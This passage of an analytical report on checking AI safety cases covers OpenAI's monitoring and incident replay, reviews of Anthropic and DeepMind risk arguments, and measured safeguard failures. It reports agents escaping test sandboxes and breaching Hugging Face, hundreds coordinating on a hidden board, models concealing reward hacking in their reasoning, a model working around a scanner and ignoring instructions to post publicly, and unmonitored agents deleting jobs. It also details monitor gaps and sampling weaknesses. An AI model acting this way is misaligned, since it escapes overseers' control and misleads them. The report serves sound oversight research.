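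The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why a projection should be checked for the particular decision it will inform. Foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch in 2003, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Crater had a reasonable record, but with debris hundreds of times smaller. It predicted deep damage to the heat shield, which the engineers discounted partly because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris. Columbia broke up on its return. Crater's record with small debris gave the engineers little reason to trust either its prediction or their correction to it.

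Under V&V 40, the assessor first writes down the question to be answered and the exact role of the simulation in answering it, then judges how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a company might simulate stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, only to choose which one to test in the laboratory, where the test can still reveal an error. If the simulation replaces the test, an error could reach patients, so the company needs much stronger evidence for the same software.

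That judgement sets the required rigour, and the company should set it before it sees the results. It then has to do three kinds of checking:

- Verification establishes that the software solves its equations correctly.
- Validation compares the simulation's predictions with measurements from the real world.
- An applicability assessment asks whether those measurements come from conditions close enough to the intended use.

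The FDA's guidance also separates validation from calibration, in which engineers adjust a model until it fits a set of data. A good fit to the data used to adjust the model is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new data. NASA's standard scores a simulation on several factors, including the quality of its inputs and how well its users know which inputs most affect the result.

None of these documents was written for AI safeguards. The FDA's guidance covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning. No equation predicts how long a criminal will keep trying to get around a safeguard, so a developer that follows the same steps will usually have weaker evidence than a stent maker.

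### Applying the steps to a filter

In the running example, the claim that the filter stops 90% of attempts is used to decide whether to deploy the model for a year with a risk limit of 5 in 100,000. The claim therefore has to hold for the people likely to attempt misuse during that year and for the version of the filter that the developer will run.

The developer can calculate how weak the filter could be before the decision would change. The risk before mitigation is 1 in 1,000, so the two safeguards must together stop at least 95% of attempts.

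| Share of the remaining attempts that the monitor stops | Share that the filter has to stop |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 0% | 95% |

If the monitor works as projected on attempts that get past the filter, a filter that stops half of all attempts is enough. If the monitor stops only half of those attempts, the filter must stop the full 90%, which leaves no safety margin. The developer therefore needs to know something about how the two safeguards fail together before deciding how rigorously to test the filter, and testing them together may be more useful than testing the filter again. High rigour is needed in any case, because a wrong decision could contribute to a catastrophe.

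One check is to confirm that the filter runs where the developer thinks it does. Engineers can send harmless marked messages through every route into the model and count how many the filter examines. They also have to confirm that the deployed version is the one the red team attacked. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers was a gap in coverage, which no measurement of the classifiers' accuracy would have found. If a filter examines only 95% of traffic, attackers who find the other 5% can avoid it however accurate it is.

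Next the developer compares the claim with results for whole attempts, not single requests, using attacks that played no part in building the filter. If the developer trained the filter on last year's successful attacks, reporting that it blocks 98% of them is calibration rather than validation, which a fresh team with new methods could provide.

Matching the data to the use is harder. The red team may work in English for two weeks, while attackers work in many languages for months. The team may test the filter on a model that answers questions, while customers connect the deployed model to tools and let it work for hours. For each difference, the developer has to say whether it makes the measured 90% too high or too low, and by how much. Barrett and colleagues, who proposed the "true enough" test for simplifications, also ask assessors to look for outside information that conflicts with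 the safety case and to explain the conflict. For the filter, this information might be a competitor's experience with a similar product.

At the end, the developer may find that it can defend 70% but not 90%. According to the table, 70% is still enough if the monitor stops 90% of what remains, but not if the monitor stops half.

### Adversarial testing

A successful attack by a red team is strong evidence, because it proves that the safeguard can fail. A red team that finds nothing gives evidence only in proportion to how hard it tried. Suppose testers would find a way past the filter at an average rate of *λ* per hour of work. The chance that they find nothing in *T* hours is then

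e^(−*λT*).

If testers work for 1,000 hours without a success, a true rate of 3 successes per 1,000 hours is still just plausible, since they would have a 5% chance of finding nothing at that rate. Attackers who spent a total of 10,000 hours on the same problem would then have about 30 successes. To show with 95% confidence that those attackers have at most a one in ten chance of any success, testers would need about 284,000 hours without one, or roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person. The thousands of hours of red-teaming behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a serious effort, but by this measure they could not by themselves rule out a success by a large population of attackers.

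The calculation also assumes that each hour of testing has the same, independent chance of beating the safeguard, and that the testers are as able as the attackers. In practice, one person runs out of ideas, so ten people working 100 hours each may learn more than one person working 1,000. A failure to beat the safeguard is more informative if the testers know how it works and earn more for beating it. A report that a red team found no serious weakness is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the team's hours, skills, access and incentives.

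A developer can also estimate how many weaknesses its testers miss. One method is to plant some known weaknesses and count how many the team finds. If it finds only two out of ten, its failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that there are none. Another method is to have two teams search without communicating. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the weaknesses that the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses, so the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. This estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for both teams to find, because the teams will then tend to miss the same ones, just as two safeguards can fail together.

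A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It discusses both this problem and the broader question of whether test results carry over to real use.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows how much an estimate changes when its inputs change. In the running example, the developer can vary each input while keeping the others at their projected values:

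| Change | Residual risk a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 100,000 |
| The unmitigated risk is twice as high | 2 in 100,000 |
| The filter stops 80% | 2 in 100,000 |
| The monitor stops 70% of the remainder | 3 in 100,000 |
| All three changes together | 12 in 100,000 |

Each error alone leaves the risk below the limit of 5 in 100,000, but together they raise it to more than twice the limit. An analysis that changes only one input at a time would miss this. Combined errors are a real danger here because one new attack method can change several inputs at once.

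The analysis also shows where more evidence would be useful. In the worked version of Clymer and colleagues' method, for instance, the result depended heavily on how long attackers kept trying. More red-teaming would not measure that, so a developer with money for one more study might do better to investigate how long real offenders persist.

Sensitivity analysis can only vary the inputs that a calculation contains. If the developer has overlooked a way to reach the model that bypasses the filter, no setting of the existing inputs will reveal it, and the estimate can be stable but wrong. The developer also has to judge how far to vary each input. If it varies the filter's effect only between 88% and 92%, the conclusion may look robust just because the range is narrow.

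### OpenAI's incident replay

OpenAI has tried a different check, running a new safeguard on the record of an old failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then expanded its internal monitoring, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026).

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's four layers. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the original agent's transcript with network logs and other records. The system can then alert a person.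 Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they could reach external services.

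The replay is useful evidence that the agents' behaviour left early signs that the new monitors can recognise. It uses real misbehaviour, which is better than an imagined attack. But it does not show that the system would have prevented the breach.

Part of the improvement comes from wider monitoring coverage. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which its misalignment monitors were not running. Even the old monitors might have given some warning if they had been switched on. Without replaying the incident through the old system, nobody can tell how much of the 30-hour lead comes from better detection and how much from monitoring these evaluations at all.

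OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident. Unless its engineers kept the recording out of their design work, the replay is closer to calibration than to validation. The new monitors ought to catch the failure that prompted them. A test on incidents the designers had never seen would be more informative. OpenAI lists simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming among its other checks, but Diario TI notes that the company published no detection rates and no independent validation of the replay.

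#### What the agents might have done differently

A recording doesn't change in response to what the monitors do. If a person had intervened, the real agents might have stopped, or some might have continued by a different route. The recording doesn't show which, because nobody intervened at that point. The 30 hours are therefore the time between when the monitors would have raised an alert and when the breach happened without one. They don't measure how long staff would have had to contain agents that were reacting to the intervention.

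Later models may also reveal less in their written reasoning, which much of the system depends on. OpenAI has observed agents that continued to exploit their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. Diario TI reports OpenAI's view that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. To avoid teaching concealment, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample and keeps the sample in training, so the model gains nothing by hiding its conduct from the monitor. That removes one incentive to conceal, but the July recording can't show how well the monitors would work on a model that conceals more.

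#### From an alert to a response

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had warnings before the real breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates that alert to 27 June. Projecting that a 30-hour warning in July would have helped means assuming that staff would have acted on it, and the recent evidence for that assumption was discouraging.

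OpenAI has since changed its procedures, and urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. But false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging on everywhere. According to Diario TI, only alerts about frontier training can page staff at any hour. Paging for other work is limited to office hours, and for internal Codex traffic it is off. The July incident began in an evaluation, and an alert about an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is twice the lead time in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For incidents outside office hours, that safeguard may matter more than further improvements in detection.

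#### The September alert

A live incident in September tested the whole process, from detection to response. During an OpenAI training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the run continued. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

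This is much better evidence than the replay because the model was free to act, the designers had not seen the incident in advance, and the result includes a human response. It counts as observation in use. However, containment failed, since the model had already reached the internet when the alert came. A fast enough attack could do damage in 18 minutes.

But the September detection was one success in the part of OpenAI's work where an alert can wake someone at any hour. It provides less support for evaluations or Codex, and even less for customers' use of OpenAI's models, where the system does not routinely send cases to the company's own reviewers. A single detection also can't give a detection rate, because the number of incidents the system missed is unknown.

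OpenAI's one direct way to look for misses is to send a random 5% of the traffic that passes the first layer to the reviewing model. If ten serious cases got past that layer in a month, the chance that the sample would contain none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a clean sample would be only mildly reassuring. A larger sample would help, but the reviewing model would also have to recognise the cases. OpenAI found that reviewers based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, but acknowledged that it had optimised the instructions for Sol. The result therefore depends on both the reviewing model and its instructions, and a change to either would call for a new test.

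METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, independently tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks from late July, before it was expanded. Diario TI reports that they found several gaps, and that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first wrote that all of them were fixed, and corrected this on 29 October. The testers described the exercise as a pilot, did not assess the later changes, and worked under terms that let OpenAI remove information it considered confidential. Their results are good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in such a system, but do not show how strong the new version is.

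### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can also ask outsiders to examine its whole argument. METR agreed with the "very low" rating of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, but found the evidence for that rating inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative, which can noticeably change the results when the sample is small.

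Another problem, which a better survey would not fix, was that the report focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that a model might speed up research substantially before that stage and so contribute to the same danger. It recommended a larger and better designed survey, along with reporting other evidence that could give an earlier warning of progress.

METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Claude Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This evidence supports the conclusion, but it doesn't justify the decision process, because Anthropic did not have it when it released the model, and the absence of reports could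 be observed only after release. If a model could automate research, a developer following the same sequence would get the warning after the risk had begun.

METR published its original review together with an updated one that reflects changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so readers can see what the reviewers first objected to. Anthropic also gave METR some non-public material, which lets the reviewers check claims that readers cannot.

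An earlier exercise had a similar result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report over several rounds, with access to extra evidence. Both accepted that assessment of the risk but doubted parts of the argument. The reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how sabotage might happen and to change some of its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

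In both cases, the reviewers had reasons for agreeing that did not appear in the published argument. That is tolerable while models are fairly weak, because much of the reassurance comes from general knowledge of what they can't do. Once models can do more, a safety case will need to include enough evidence to support its conclusion.

### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can examine such a case with little help from the developer. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create, so their review is not an independent test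 of whether the method works.

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. This is an inability argument, so it does not depend on a special safeguard, but it does rely on ordinary human oversight to stop a less stealthy model.

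#### Procedure

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately and noted their concerns, to avoid influencing each other. They then examined its scope and logic, built their own description of the system, and worked out how an AI model used inside the company might cause severe harm. Some weighed the test evidence while others looked for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

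The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for supporting evidence. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the hazards before reading the developer's, since people who start from a list of hazards tend to overlook what it leaves out.

A credibility assessment starts with questions about a safety case's scope and use, because assessors need the answers to judge how much rigour the case requires. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, hundreds of deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment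 or had written it only as research.

#### Weaknesses in the argument

The reviewers found counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from a single change that passed through the normal controls without any stealth.

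The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, while estimates of the CrowdStrike losses reach $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both examples weaken the claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that oversight may be better at catching saboteurs than mistakes, but a saboteur could submit a change that looks like a mistake.

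For the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose an assessor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack dangerous stealth capabilities, and a model without them would fail a set of stealth tests 99% of the time. If a model with them would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the assessor's confidence that the model lacks them to 95%. If a model with them would fail half the time, because the tests are too narrow or because it fails on purpose, a failure raises that confidence only to 66%.

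The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters to the safety case, that the model lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. The case did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and several tests overlapped. The two people who did this work found it useful because it forced them to examine the evidence closely, but did not find the outputs directly useful.

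#### Unresolved defeaters and missing confidence

DeepMind's case was more candid than most published justifications because it listed several defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail. DeepMind called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk from these defeaters nor explained why that risk was acceptable. Listing a defeater doesn't reduce the doubt it creates, so if one concerns human oversight, for instance, the developer still has to find evidence that the oversight works, narrow its claim, or accept a stated amount of risk.

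The safety case also contained no assessment of confidence in its main claim. The reviewers did not estimate it either, because they thought a figure would mean little while the logic was incomplete and the defeaters were unresolved. The argument-failure formula therefore has no value for P(*A*), the probability that the argument is sound, so a decision-maker who accepts the case has to guess it. The reviewers recommend that developers at least name the parts of their argument they consider weakest.

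The counter-cases were objections to DeepMind's reliance on tests of behaviour, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model alone. The objection about oversight applies to many projected mitigations. An AI system can work faster than the staff supervising it, produce more than they can read, and make the same error in many places at once, so a developer may be wrong to expect staff to supervise it as they would a colleague. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may also stop looking carefully. Measurements of how people perform under those conditions would support a projection about oversight better than an analogy with managing employees.

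The review applied the standards for a deployment decision to a document that may have been only a research exercise, and DeepMind may have further unpublished analysis. The reviewers had limited contact with the company and say the gaps reflect the state of the field. But their counterexamples and logical objections do not depend on unpublished information, so any developer that wants to reuse the argument will have to answer them.

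#### Time and understanding

A single round of comments took about four person-months. With closer contact, the reviewers could have returned the case as soon as they saw the early problems, and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its hazards. They leave open whether a review could fit a commercial release schedule. If a developer requests a review a week before launch, there will probably be time to check the document's wording and catch obvious omissions, but not to repeat a test or build a better safeguard.

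Even a thorough review may not influence the decision if the executives making it do not understand the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a personal statement of what they understand about the safety case, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. Others could then test whether the decision-makers can explain the case, predict what would happen if an assumption failed, and revise their view when the evidence changes. The researchers designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

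## How have credited mitigations and benefits performed when measured?

Outside reviewers can examine only the parts of a system that a safety case describes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. In August the company disclosed that its blocking biological classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, had not run on those platforms for eleven months. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic learned that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed off from it.

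### Anthropic's classifier gap

In its February report, Anthropic listed the protections it relied on to keep its more capable models from helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. They included real-time classifiers, which red-teamers and bug-bounty hunters had attacked, repairs for known jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model files. Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted users with legitimate reasons to work without the classifiers. According to an earlier Anthropic document, this vetting covers the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

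Anyone outside Anthropic who could get unfiltered answers should therefore have passed the company's checks first, but the contractors had not. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 of them generated roughly 133 million exchanges between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

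| Assumption | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Classifiers examine conversations with the protected models | They did not run on any traffic through the contractor platforms |
| Anthropic vets people who are exempt from the classifiers | Outside vendors did the vetting, and many could not have screened out the attackers the classifiers were for |
| Anthropic can review suspicious conversations later | The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged |

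The last row is a real case of common-cause failure. A single setting, which Anthropic had intended only for internal use, disabled a safeguard and the record that might have exposed its absence. In the running example, suppose 5% of attempts came through a route where neither the filter nor the monitor worked. Even if the two safeguards together still stopped 99% of all other attempts, the residual risk would be

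1/1,000 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) = 5.95 in 100,000.

That is six times the projected risk and above the developer's limit of 5 in 100,000. A stronger filter would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the route it doesn't cover.

The 5% here is a share of attempts, which may differ greatly from a share of traffic. Contractor conversations could be a tiny part of Anthropic's traffic and still attract a large part of the misuse if attackers knew about the gap, or none if no attacker ever noticed it.

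#### What the review found

Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent through the platforms during the gap. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

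Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous but thinks a single conversation could matter a great deal to someone stuck on one step.

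The review is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts, since people read all of them, but less so about the red-teaming group, where misuse would be easiest to mistake for legitimate work. If 19 of those 378 transcripts (5%) had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which none of the published accounts report.

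Anthropic found no misuse but still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The February rating had assumed that the classifiers covered these conversations, which was false whether or not anyone took advantage of the gap. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, which in terms of the argument-failure formula means it had less confidence in the argument's other premises.

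Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the classifiers performed worse than tested where they ran. The red-team evidence about how hard they are to beat is as good as before, but it never applied where they were missing.

A smaller failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. The contractors who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview could use it for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. A safety case that credited the 90-minute response would also have to count the two weeks of access without classifiers.

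### Isolation in cybersecurity tests

Developers test a model's hacking skills by giving it targets to attack inside a closed environment. They often switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests, so the safety of the test depends on the environment staying closed.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in such a test. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The test had wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach the outside world or each other. If an agent that finds a weakness can tell hundreds of others, many agents are far more likely to misbehave together than an estimate that treats each run as a separate trial would imply.

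OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations, so it relied mainly on isolation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later tightened its isolation and monitoring, which took significant money and research time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

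Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 runs from its own evaluations and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

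OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic misconfigured its evaluations, accidentally giving the models internet access. Better barriers would address the first problem. For the second, someone needed to check from inside the test environment that the internet was unreachable, which takes far less skill than attacking a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted software). As with the contractor platforms, Anthropic had credited a safeguard that was absent.

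Thezvi uses the episode to question a different part of Anthropic's argument, the August report's judgment that automated monitoring would likely reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic did not notice these break-ins until the events at OpenAI prompted a search. rud.is reports that they happened in a category of internal traffic of which Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2%. If the monitor had selected whole runs at that rate, it would have had about a 0.6% chance of examining at least one of the three. The real chance was probably higher because a run contains many requests, but the monitor could easily have worked as designed and still missed all three.

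Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of incidents like these. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Thezvi strongly disagrees that the arguments support the lower rating, and senior people inside Anthropic argued both ways. Either way, the company allowed for the possibility that its argument was wrong, in line with the argument-failure formula, though it moved one step on a verbal scale instead of doing a calculation.

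### Monitoring inside Anthropic

The February report relied on internal monitoring, along with security controls and alignment audits, to keep the risk of sabotage very low. In August Anthropic published measurements of this monitoring. An automated monitor flags suspicious behaviour, and a second stage removes likely false alarms so researchers can read the most serious cases, about 50 a week. According to thezvi, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases.

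That may be a sensible trade, since researchers can't read everything. Some loss is tolerable if a misbehaving model acts repeatedly, because each act is another chance to detect it. With a 30% detection rate and ten independent acts, the chance of catching at least one is about 97%. But if the second stage discards a particular kind of behaviour every time, ten acts are no easier to catch than one. A safety case therefore needs evidence of which genuine cases the filter loses, as well as how many.

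Monitoring was missing in another incident. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

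Anthropic's monitors read a model's written reasoning, which should not affect its training rewards because that could teach the model to conceal its conduct. But Anthropic also found that the reasoning had accidentally influenced rewards in an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5.

Thezvi reads these figures as lower bounds and reports that Anthropic thinks the exposure substantially damaged monitoring of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more. These repeated discoveries may be more informative than any of the percentages, because a developer that has wrongly believed several times that it had fixed a problem should be less confident the next time.

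### OpenAI's long-running model

The failures so far involved safeguards that were absent, misconfigured or incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes tests that ran as intended but did not cover the behaviour that caused problems.

OpenAI built a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and that, according to the company, had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI ran its existing evaluations on the model before a limited group of staff began using it under monitoring. The staff then saw it do things that the evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

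In one case the model was trying to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which called for a public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying for an hour, found a weakness and posted the result publicly.

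OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. OpenAI could stop the model but couldn't take back the information. The consequences here were harmless, and arguably useful to the other participants. If the information had been dangerous, a fast response after publication would have achieved much less than a developer might assume in a safety case.

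In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner while openly stating that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

| Assumption behind the earlier safeguards | What the longer runs revealed |
|---|---|
| A model stops or asks for help when it meets a barrier | The model kept looking for a way past it |
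| Checking each action is enough | Acceptable actions could add up to an unacceptable result |
| A model remembers its instructions | Models became worse at this during long runs |
| Pre-deployment evaluations resemble real use | Real runs were longer and gave more chances for unwanted actions |

Persistence alone can greatly increase a model's success rate. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a weakness on each try and stops after five tries, it succeeds in about 5% of runs. A model with the same chance on each try that makes 200 tries succeeds in about 87%. An evaluation that ends after five tries would give both models the same score.

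OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. It tested these changes by running the model in reconstructions of a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

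In this test, the model could take new actions and respond to the safeguards, whereas the replay of the Hugging Face incident used a recording. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour again, so a run without incident might reflect chance rather than better protection. OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate or say how many situations it tried.

The "low severity" judgement also depended partly on luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. Grading a miss by the damage it caused can understate the danger of a similar miss under slightly different conditions.

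OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It published this statement the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The two do not conflict, because the statement was about monitored internal use of the long-running model and the attack came from an evaluation. Still, a reader would have been badly wrong to infer from the statement that OpenAI's models in general were under control.

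Before the limited deployment, a safety case based on the old evaluations would have overstated how well the model behaved. Monitoring during that deployment corrected the error while only a small group had access. This supports crediting a gradual release, provided the developer watches the early stage closely and is willing to stop.

### Automated driving

The AI incidents provide evidence about safeguards, but very little about offsetting benefits. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical software flaws in one month, but that figure, like Mozilla's count of bugs, does not measure attacks prevented. Automated cars offer a better comparison because researchers projected the benefit of deploying them before they were widely available, and later studies counted crashes on real roads.

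#### The projection

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published *The Enemy of Good*. They asked how safe automated cars should be before the public can use them. They used a model to compare allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Waiting avoids some crashes by early automated cars, but it leaves people driving in the meantime. Kalra and Groves estimated total road deaths under many combinations of assumptions, such as how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives under nearly all combinations, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination, in many cases over half a million more.

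This is an argument for accepting a known risk early because the expected benefit is larger. Unlike in most arguments about AI catastrophe, the risk and the benefit are both measured in road deaths, and the people exposed to the new risk were already exposed to the old one.

#### The measurement

Waymo researchers compared the crash rates of the company's driverless ride-hailing cars with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The data run to the end of January 2025. The human baseline came from crash records for the same areas, with similar types of vehicle and road, because a national average would have included motorways and empty rural roads where Waymo seldom drove.

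| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 82% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% |

The 95% confidence interval for intersection crashes was 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types in the study showed a statistically significant increase.

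These differences are large and come from cars in ordinary traffic. But Waymo's researchers made the comparison, and the company chooses where its cars drive and when it expands. The miles came mainly from streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare or absent. The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful driver. Differences in reporting probably understate Waymo's advantage, since people don't report every minor crash to the police.

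#### How far the measurement tests the projection

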